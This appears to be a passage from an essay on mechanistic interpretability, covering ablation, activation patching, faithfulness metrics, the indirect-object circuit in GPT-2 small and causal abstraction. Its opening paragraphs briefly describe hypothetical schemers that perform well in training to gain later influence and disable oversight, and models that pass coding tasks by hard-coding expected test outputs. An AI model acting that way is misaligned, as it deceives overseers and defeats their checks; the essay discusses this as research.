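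A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three main candidates. "Fitness-seekers" aim to be selected, or aim for something close to that, such as reward. "Schemers" have some other long-term aim and perform well in training to gain influence later. "Kludges" are bundles of narrower aims that happened to work well in training, such as pleasing the user. If training rewards a model for passing a programming exercise by writing in the expected test results instead of solving the problem, all three would do it. After deployment, a schemer might try to disable oversight, but a kludge would be unlikely to, because nothing in its training resembled that strategy.

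The objective therefore counts against patterns that would have scored badly, but it leaves several very different motives possible. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises a similar worry that training may improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its motives. The follow-up post to the behavioural selection model also acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its aims, which could be the main influence on them, and motives that spread between AI systems as customs spread between people.

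None of this identifies a component's function. A cognitive pattern might be spread over hundreds of attention heads, and an induction head could be equally useful in a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge.

### In defence of the objective

The arguments about learned goals do little to weaken McCoy and colleagues' approach, which predicts a model's errors without assuming that the model wants anything. Similarly, the problem of storing seeds can explain nutcrackers' memory even if the birds don't want to leave descendants. Ku and colleagues add that the training objective is one of the few things about a language model that people understand well, because people wrote it down. Researchers can reason from it without access to the weights, which many companies keep secret.

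Explaining a network by its training objective also suggests tests that researchers might otherwise miss. An ordinary test of cipher decoding would use ordinary sentences, and a model could pass it while failing on improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues present the method as a way of moving from why a model is as it is to how it might work, and from there to what it will do. The question of how it might work is the most useful one for someone studying components. For example, internet text is full of repeated names and phrases, which is a good reason to look for a mechanism that copies, although we can't infer from this that the mechanism will be a pair of attention heads.

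The method's weakness is that it can accommodate a good deal of contrary evidence. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability estimates for an event and its opposite do not reliably add up to one, although an ideal reasoner's would. They treat such departures as behaviour to explain at the algorithmic or implementation level. This is sensible, and it has led to good research on human judgement, but researchers who explain failures at another level need to state in advance which failures would count against their account. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that teleological explanations have misled biologists, and they do not expect the training objective to explain every property of a model.

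The experiments compared common tasks with rare ones and probable sentences with improbable ones, which are differences in the training text rather than in the training objective. In the peer-reviewed version, McCoy and colleagues grant that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its output, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on frequent tasks. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the training text shaped these models, but much weaker evidence that next-word prediction shaped them in a way that another loss would not. Separating the effects of the text and the loss would require training models on the same text with different losses.

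## What interventions on a trained network can establish

McCoy and colleagues varied language models' prompts but did not change the models' components. To test whether an attention head is for copying, an experimenter has to change the head and see how copying is affected.

### What counts as an intervention

When a barometer falls a storm often follows, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one on. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this difference. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he defined an intervention on a variable X with respect to another variable Y. Slightly simplified, it is a change that meets four conditions:

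- It sets the value of X.
- While it lasts, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- If it affects Y at all, it does so only through X.
- It is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that does not act through X.

Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

Ablating a head meets these conditions almost perfectly. Let X be the head's output and Y the logit of "sat". The experimenter's code overwrites X, so X no longer depends on the text, and the code changes nothing else that could affect Y. Injecting a drug into a rat's brain meets the conditions much less well, because the drug tends to spread beyond the intended tissue. A careless experimenter can still violate the fourth condition when ablating a head, for instance by ablating it only on difficult prompts.

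Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. The lowest rung covers whether certain activations go together with refusals, and the middle rung covers whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest rung covers whether different activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it had complied with. Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher one.

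Joshi and colleagues think that researchers can rarely verify counterfactual claims, the highest rung of the causal ladder, which seems too pessimistic about simple cases. An experimenter can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is still difficult to decide which replacement value to use and which other activations to hold fixed, and the result can depend on both.

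### What to put in a component's place

When an experimenter ablates a head, later components still need an input, so the experimenter has to replace the head's output with some number. Suppose a head outputs 11 if a name has occurred before and 9 if it hasn't, and a later component responds to how far that output is above or below 10.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0. The later component then receives a value ten below its usual midpoint, which never happened in training, so it may respond strangely. Mean ablation uses the head's average output, here about 10, which doesn't indicate whether the name is new. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text chosen at random. This value is normal, but it may be wrong for the current text, such as 11 when the name is new.

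Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the two kinds of damage in this example. Ablation deletes information, but the replacement value can also mislead the rest of the network, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that harmed the model's performance least. They tested this optimal ablation on one task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. For the median component, it did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. The optimal constant contains no more information about the text than zero does, so the extra damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing. A large drop in performance after zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was contributing much.

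Zero and mean ablation also test different things. Mean ablation removes only the part of a component's output that varies across a chosen set of texts. If a head signals in all of these texts that the next word is a name, its average output does too, so mean ablation tests only whether the head helps to choose between names. Zero ablation removes both the signal that a name comes next and the information about which name it is.

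Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with a tiny network compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. The only useful information that one connection gives an attention head is the characters' positions. This connection makes no difference under resample ablation but is essential under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because the calculation needs the positions, but they are the same in every text.

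### Patching in two directions

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. For example, one run might use the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the other a corrupted version that begins with "The dog" instead. An induction head can find the earlier "cat" in the original text and raise the logit of "sat", but the corrupted version has no earlier "cat".

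In noising, an experimenter copies the head's activation from the corrupted run into the original one. If the logit of "sat" falls, the prediction depended on what the head supplied. In denoising, the experimenter copies the original activation into the corrupted run. If the logit of "sat" rises, the head's information was enough to restore the prediction, given everything else in the network.

As Joshi and colleagues note, noising gives evidence about whether a component is necessary, and denoising about whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads could do the job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising one restores the prediction. If both heads are needed, noising one ruins the prediction, while denoising only one does little to restore it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss some contributing components.

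The same choice arises for whole circuits, where an experimenter can also change either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations and the result that each should have if the circuit is the right one:

| Text | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Corrupt the circuit | The model fails at the task |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model succeeds again |
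| Original | Corrupt everything else | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The model still fails |

Corrupting everything outside the circuit is a stricter test than only restoring the circuit. If the experimenter only restores the circuit, information from the original text can leave it and reach the output through other components. Corrupting those components prevents this.

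### The faithfulness ratio

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit is working. A common formula is:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (whole-model score − fully ablated score)

The score is often the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Suppose the whole model scores 3.5, the circuit alone scores 2.9, and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 excludes the score that the model gets without the circuit.

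A circuit can score higher than the model it came from, so the ratio of its score to the model's can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a ratio of 3.48 for one circuit. Such a circuit is a poor description of how the model performs the task because it performs the task better than the model does. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but it means only that the circuit and the model have the same average score.

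### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most tested circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small uses it to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

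A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. To find the heads that carry it out, Wang and colleagues made corrupted sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They then worked backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, changes what a head sends along chosen routes only, which separates its direct effect on the logits from its effects through other heads. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

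| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the position after the first |
| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
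| Negative name mover | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if an experimenter ablates the name movers |

Further tests support each label. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention share of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

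The induction heads are the most instructive case for function claims, because the same heads contribute copying to one capacity and position information to another. On random repeated sequences, they match and copy as Olsson and colleagues describe. Here, however, they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and copying it would not help. Later heads use their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads from other sentences. When they changed the position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8 per cent as much. A researcher who had tested the induction heads only on repeated passages would have missed their role in supplying position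 information.

To measure how much the circuit recovers, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, using averages from the corrupted sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 for the whole model to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of it. They did not subtract the score of a fully ablated model, but that score should be close to zero here, because the averages contain no information about which names are in the sentence.

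The account also predicted a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Adding a sentence about John did not have this effect, so the extra length was not the cause.

### How well the circuit has held up

The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the method of measurement. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with reasonable variations, such as ablating connections instead of heads, or using resampled values instead of averages. Some versions gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which specifies connections and positions, had a median well above 100 per cent.

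Even the order of the arithmetic affects how closely a circuit appears to match the full model. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before taking the ratio of circuit to model. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent, but the individual ratios are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the ratio varies widely between real prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

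Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried sentences in which "Mary" occurs two or three times and "John" still occurs twice. The three-step algorithm should fail on these, since every name is a duplicate. They ran both the whole model and the original circuit, and divided one logit difference by the other:

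| Sentences | Whole model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the whole model because of how it was tested. Ablating everything outside the circuit cut off every route into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit could therefore detect only that "John" was repeated, however often "Mary" occurred, so it always suppressed "John", the wrong answer.

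Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and found all the original heads again, with a few additional connections. Their results support the claim that these heads help the model find the indirect object, but count against the claim that the heads do so by the three steps alone.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict statistical tests. On a random prompt, a circuit and its model should be equally likely to outperform each other. With the circuit removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the whole model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections. Circuits that people had built into networks passed all three tests, an induction circuit passed the second and third, and the indirect-object circuit passed none. Shi and colleagues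 note that the circuits researchers have found are still far from random collections of components.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit performs, but claims about function often specify what a component calculates. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to test such claims. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then takes one part's activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. This is activation patching with a definite prediction, because the algorithm determines exactly how the output should change.

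Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that it first calculates *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*, and that a component *h* stores 2*S*. Given (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3, *h* is 6 and the output is 6. Given (4, 5, 0), *S* is 9 and *h* is 18. If the hypothesis is right and the experimenter replaces the 6 in *h* in the first run with the 18 from the second, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If *h* stored only *a*, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if *h* did nothing, the output would stay at 6.

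A swap can also be informative when it should leave the output unchanged. For (2, 1, 7), *a* + *b* is again 3, so inserting that value of *h* into the first run should leave the output at 6. If *h* stored only *a*, the output would be 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

The general condition uses two translations. One of them, τ, turns the network's values into the algorithm's values. The other, ω, turns an intervention *i* on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Writing *L* for the network and *H* for the algorithm, the condition is that for every permitted *i*:

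τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

In the example, τ halves *h*, and ω turns "set *h* to 18" into "set *S* to 9". Running the altered network and translating the result gives *S* = 9 and an output of 12, as does running the altered algorithm.

Few real networks match the algorithm's predictions on every swap, so researchers report the percentage of swaps on which they do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore describes work on large models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction.

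### Does causal abstraction explain what a network computes?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a system implements an algorithm only if its parts affect one another in the way the algorithm's steps do. They start from Woodward's view that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it. An algorithm describes which steps would change if others did, so it is a causal description. If the corresponding parts of a system don't affect one another in that way, citing the algorithm can't explain what the system does.

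Researchers trained a neural network on a task from animal psychology. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the results. The researchers looked for these steps in the network. No set of neurons corresponded to a step, but directions in activation space that combine several neurons did.

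Allowing such combinations means that a translation can find a step in a circuit that the circuit never performs. For example, a circuit might calculate the final answer in one go from all four pictures and separately record whether the shapes match, without ever comparing the faces. The answer and the record of the shapes together determine whether the faces match, so a suitable translation still finds "the faces match" in the circuit. Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, with no limit on the translation, one can map any algorithm for a task onto almost any sufficiently large network that performs the task.

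Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even these strange mappings if the aim is only to control one well-defined behaviour, because the mapping specifies which changes to make. They think that predicting behaviour on new inputs requires more. If a child solves the task by comparing matches, she should also be able to solve it with arrows in place of faces, and the same internal state should represent that two arrows match. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this. They suggest that allowing only simple mappings, such as linear combinations of activations, may help. Researchers would then need to set the limit in advance and test the mapping on inputs they didn't use to find it.

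On this argument, there is also a sense in which a component can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the relevant component to "different", the component misrepresents the faces and the network answers incorrectly. This judgment doesn't depend on the network's history. But the standard behind it comes from the task and the algorithm, so only someone with reason to assign that task to the network has reason to accept it.

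### Contributing to a capacity or only making it possible

A component can be necessary for copying even if copying is not its function. Ablating the component from the earlier example, which keeps activations within a workable range, would ruin copying, just as cutting off oxygen to the brain would ruin arithmetic. A circuit that left this component out would also score low on a faithfulness test.

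One way to detect such preconditions is to check how specific the damage is. If ablating a component also ruins grammar, arithmetic and everything else, we learn little from its effect on copying. But specific damage can mislead too, because copying may just be more fragile than other capacities. To rule out this explanation, neuropsychologists who study brain injuries look for a double dissociation. In a network, this would mean that ablating one head damages copying but spares grammatical agreement, while ablating another does the reverse.

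A double dissociation is good evidence that two capacities depend on partly different components, but its absence doesn't show that a head has no function. The induction heads in GPT-2 small help predict both repeated passages and indirect objects, so ablating them should affect both. Whether an effect counts as specific also depends on which tasks the experimenter thinks to include.

Carl Craver proposed another test in 2007, which he called mutual manipulability. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and triggering the behaviour changes the part. For an induction head, an ordinary ablation tests the first condition. To test the second, one could give the network a sequence of random tokens followed by either the same sequence or new tokens. The head's attention to matching positions should rise sharply when the sequence repeats.

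The first half of the test excludes a component that responds to repetition but has no effect on the output, much as heart sounds vary with the heartbeat without helping to circulate the blood. The second half should exclude a component that only keeps activations in range, which passes the first half but does the same thing whether or not anything repeats.

Mutual manipulability is a less selective test in networks than this suggests. The only way to engage a behaviour is to change the input, which alters activations throughout the network, including many that play no part in copying. Comparing texts that differ only in whether they repeat reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The test is most useful when the part changes in the specific way its proposed role requires, for example when its attention to matching positions increases.

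### When a result applies beyond the experiment

Even a well-designed experiment tests only certain texts and certain changes. Joshi and colleagues argue that many interpretability claims go further than their evidence. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the experiments supported. For example, some researchers used patching to show that a component affects a behaviour, then called the result "the" circuit, although other circuits might work equally well. The estimate depends on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted words such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of the wording is only a convention of the field.

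Joshi and colleagues are mainly concerned with which hypotheses an experiment can tell apart. If positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no analysis of that dataset can distinguish a component that responds to sentiment from one that responds to topic. The two hypotheses predict different responses to a negative film review. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what they are estimating, which changes they made, which alternative hypotheses would have given the same results, and which assumptions must hold for a result to carry over to new cases.

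Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should instead aim for success on well-chosen practical tasks and judge their methods by the results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies expecting success on another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first but fail on the second. The sentences about Mary support this reply, since a circuit that recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance on one kind of sentence was misleading about how the model handled another.

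### Two networks with the same weights

Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Varying the texts and the replacement values can likewise separate many hypotheses about what a head does, but not hypotheses about the head's history, however good the experiments are.

The result *R* of any experiment on a finished network depends on the weights *w*, the input *x* and the intervention *i*:

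*R* = *f*(*w*, *x*, *i*)

This formula does not include the training history. The two networks described earlier have exactly the same weights, but one was trained by gradient descent and the other was written by hand. Every ablation, patch and interchange intervention therefore gives the same result in both. If copying is the selected effect of the head in the trained network, it is not the selected effect of the corresponding head in the handwritten one, and no inference-time intervention can reveal which head is which.

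Nobody could write a large language model by hand, so its weights are good evidence that it was trained. Millikan made a similar point about organisms when she called present organisation evidence of a history of selection. But the inference relies on knowledge of how networks come about, which the ablations don't provide. Knowing that a network was trained also doesn't settle how a copying head arose. The same weights could result from a training run in which better copying lowered the loss and strengthened the head, or from one in which the head first formed as a by-product and turned out to copy.

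Causal-role claims are equally true of both networks, so none of this counts against them. Geiger and colleagues likewise want a notion of implementation that does not depend on how a system learned. An experimenter can establish that a head's copying helps the network continue repeated passages, for a stated range of texts and a stated replacement value. With interchange interventions, the experimenter can also establish what the head passes on, such as a position rather than a name.

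The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit illustrate a limit of such tests. Ablating them raises the logit difference, so they make the model's answer worse on indirect-object sentences. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. An experimenter could ablate them on a large sample of ordinary text and measure whether the average loss rises. If it did, the heads would be useful in the trained model, but whether training kept them because they hedged would still depend on what happened while the weights were changing.

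## Redundancy, self-repair and circuits that are not unique

Ablating a negative name mover makes GPT-2 small better at choosing the right name, but this does not show that the head's function is to make the model worse. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a recollection recorded in 2006, warned neurologists against this kind of inference. If a radio howls after someone removes a part, that does not mean the part was a howl suppressor. Removing it leaves a different system, in which every other part has new surroundings and may work differently.

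Engineers fit some radio components to prevent howling, which happens when an amplifier's output leaks back into its input. Removing one of these would make the radio howl, but removing the volume control might do the same by leaving the amplifier at full power. To tell the two cases apart, we have to find out what the part does to the signal while the radio works normally.

### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

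Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The 6502 and a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate it running the original games.

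Jonas and Kording removed the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because its removal stops only that game, since transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game.

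The experiment also does not show that the 1,565 transistors have no function. The simulation covered only the start of three games, and some of these transistors presumably carry out operations that none of the games uses at that stage. Observing the transistors without removing them was no more reliable a guide to their function. The activity of a few closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness.

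Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor could repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to this, for instance by testing how a model copies repeated random tokens. Jonas and Kording also say that a hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could think of the right one. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against using ablation to discover functions than against testing a definite hypothesis by intervention, as researchers do with interchange interventions.

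### When other heads compensate

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that when an experimenter ablates important attention heads, backup heads increase their own contribution. The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit are an example. McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. When Jonas and Kording removed a transistor, the other transistors did not compensate in this way.

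This self-repair requires no retraining. Removing an earlier head changes the inputs to later heads, so their outputs change within the same run.

Components can also do the same work at the same time even in an undamaged network. Dutta and colleagues (2024), as cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that when Meta's language model Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step, several pathways supplied the answer simultaneously, each using a different part of the text.

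A small invented case shows why ablation can miss both arrangements. Suppose heads A and B send signals *a* and *b* to a later component, which raises the logit of "sat" by the sum of the signals, up to a maximum of 4:

rise = min(*a* + *b*, 4)

In a parallel network, heads A and B both always send 4. In a backup network, A sends 4 and B, which comes later, makes up whatever is missing, so *b* = 4 − *a*. B therefore sends 0 when A is working and 4 when A sends 0.

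| What the experimenter does | Rise in the parallel network | Rise in the backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Ablates A | 4 | 4 |
| Ablates B | 4 | 4 |
| Ablates both | 0 | 0 |
| Ablates A and holds B at its usual output | 4 | 0 |

An experimenter who ablated one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the prediction. Ablating both corrects this mistake but does not show whether this is the backup network, in which A alone produces the normal prediction and B takes over when A is removed. Ablating A while holding B at its usual output does show this, because B then cannot respond to the loss of A.

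Compensation is often only partial. If B could supply at most 3, ablating A would lower the rise from 4 to 3, whereas ablating A with B held fixed would lower it from 4 to 0. The share of the damage that B repairs is then:

1 − (fall when B can respond) / (fall when B is held fixed) = 1 − 1/4 = 75 per cent

An ordinary ablation would therefore make A's contribution look a quarter of its real size. Testing every combination of heads for such cases quickly becomes impractical, since even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. It is quicker to ablate one head and record which others change their output.

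B is a functional equivalent of A in Hempel's sense, because either head can meet the need, which is a rise of 4 in the logit. If the network still predicts "sat", we can infer only that A, B or something else is supplying the signal. This is the weaker conclusion that Hempel allowed, but in a network an experimenter can also identify the substitute and measure how much of the need it meets. Both results may vary with the text. For example, a head that replaces a name mover on sentences about Mary and John might not help with repeated passages, so it would be an equivalent for one capacity but not the other.

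### Is a backup head for backing up?

A spare wheel is for replacing a punctured one, even if the car never has a puncture, because the manufacturer put it in the boot for that purpose. Nobody put backup heads into a language model to replace other heads, so calling them "backups" describes what they do when other heads are ablated but doesn't settle what their function is.

On Cummins's definition, whether B has a function depends on which capacity we are explaining. In the backup network, B contributes nothing to the intact network's prediction of "sat", but it does contribute to the network's capacity to keep predicting "sat" when A fails. That capacity is real, but if A never fails outside the laboratory, it is useful only to researchers.

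On a selected-effects account, B's function is to back up A only if compensating for A helped to explain why B developed or persisted. Some networks are trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so a head that compensated for the missing activations could have lowered the loss. Without dropout, A would never have been missing altogether, but it might have been weak on some texts, and B could have lowered the loss by copying wherever A did not. Ablating A would then produce an extreme version of something that happens in ordinary text.

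The compensation might also be an accident. Many transformers rescale activations before they enter a component, so removing one large signal makes the remaining signals relatively larger. This could produce some repair even if no head has that function. An experimenter could look for ordinary texts on which A is naturally weak and check whether B becomes more active. If it did, and if ablating B on those texts raised the loss, then filling in for A, however it arose, would be a useful part of the network's normal operation.

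### Counting explanations in a tiny network

Networks can contain extra components, such as backup heads. Separately, several different explanations of the same network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true.

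For each possible circuit, the researchers deleted the rest of the network and tested whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "A and B", whose value matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Two ways of computing XOR are:

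- check that A or B is true, and that they are not both true;
- check whether A is true without B, or B is true without A.

These algorithms give the same answers by different steps. If A is true and B is false, both checks in the first algorithm succeed, but only one in the second does. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons whose responses to interchange interventions exactly matched the steps of either algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had thought of only one algorithm could have found it in the network, confirmed it with interventions and never looked for the other.

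Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700, leaving out networks in which they found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four made no significant further difference. They had expected a reduction because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity.

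These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from a little noise that the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model receives far more varied inputs, but it also has far more components that could form alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues took a step in that direction with a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate the circuits only in its final layers, where they found 3,209.

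The searches for algorithms used simple translations, in which each group of neurons stood for a value of true or false. Sutter and colleagues' proof shows that without such limits, almost any sufficiently large network matches any algorithm for its task. This is partly because, if a layer's activations are different for every input, they determine the input and so the value of every step in any algorithm that starts from it. A complicated enough translation can calculate that value from the activations even if the network never does.

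How much we can learn from a successful interchange intervention therefore depends on how tightly we restrict the translation. Méloux and colleagues' results show that even fairly tight restrictions can leave a neuron with two incompatible roles. It might be for detecting "A or B" on one explanation and "A without B" on another. This ambiguity is about what the neuron computes now, so it would remain even if everyone used "function" in Cummins's sense.

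### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five models from Pythia, a family of language models trained on public text. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each test text contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training text, using four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

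For each combination of the five models and five conditions, they generated three sets of texts and extracted a circuit from each set, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. They extracted the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted text that has no repetition, and drops the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

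The circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections than circuits for common ones. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number found in at least one of the circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and might suggest that the model copies rare words by a slightly different mechanism.

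Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether connections that appeared in only one condition were specialised for it by adding them to the connections that appeared in all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the extra connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. The gain on the other conditions was thus 97 per cent of the gain on the original one, compared with 81 per cent in the smallest model. Specialised connections would have helped much less outside their own condition. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the extra connections reappeared in all three extractions for the condition they came from.

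The connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those shared by all five recovered much less, from 71.4 per cent in the smallest model down to 13.7 per cent in the largest. The common mechanism is therefore hard to write down as a fixed list of connections, although the connections shared by all five conditions included most of those between previous-token heads and induction heads.

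The researchers also swapped activations between texts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both texts came from the same band. The models did settle on their final prediction in later layers when the words were rare. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization", because the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

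To check whether these tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from earlier in the text if the text began with one cue, and ignore the text and answer from a memorised table if it began with the other. Seven models learned both rules, and ablations confirmed that six of these used different components for each. The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211 on average, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions under one rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

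### How coarse tests hide the differences

Many earlier studies would have missed the mismatch because they used a coarse evaluation, which keeps all of a head's connections if the head belongs to the circuit. Suppose a head sends signals to twenty other components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. A strict evaluation would corrupt the other nineteen, but a coarse one leaves them intact, so the score includes the contributions of connections that the discovery method rejected.

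Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all five conditions in both ways. The coarse method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, so an incomplete circuit could appear almost perfect. This is a particular problem when comparing circuits, because two circuits that share few connections can score similarly through connections that neither contains.

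### How far the Pythia results go

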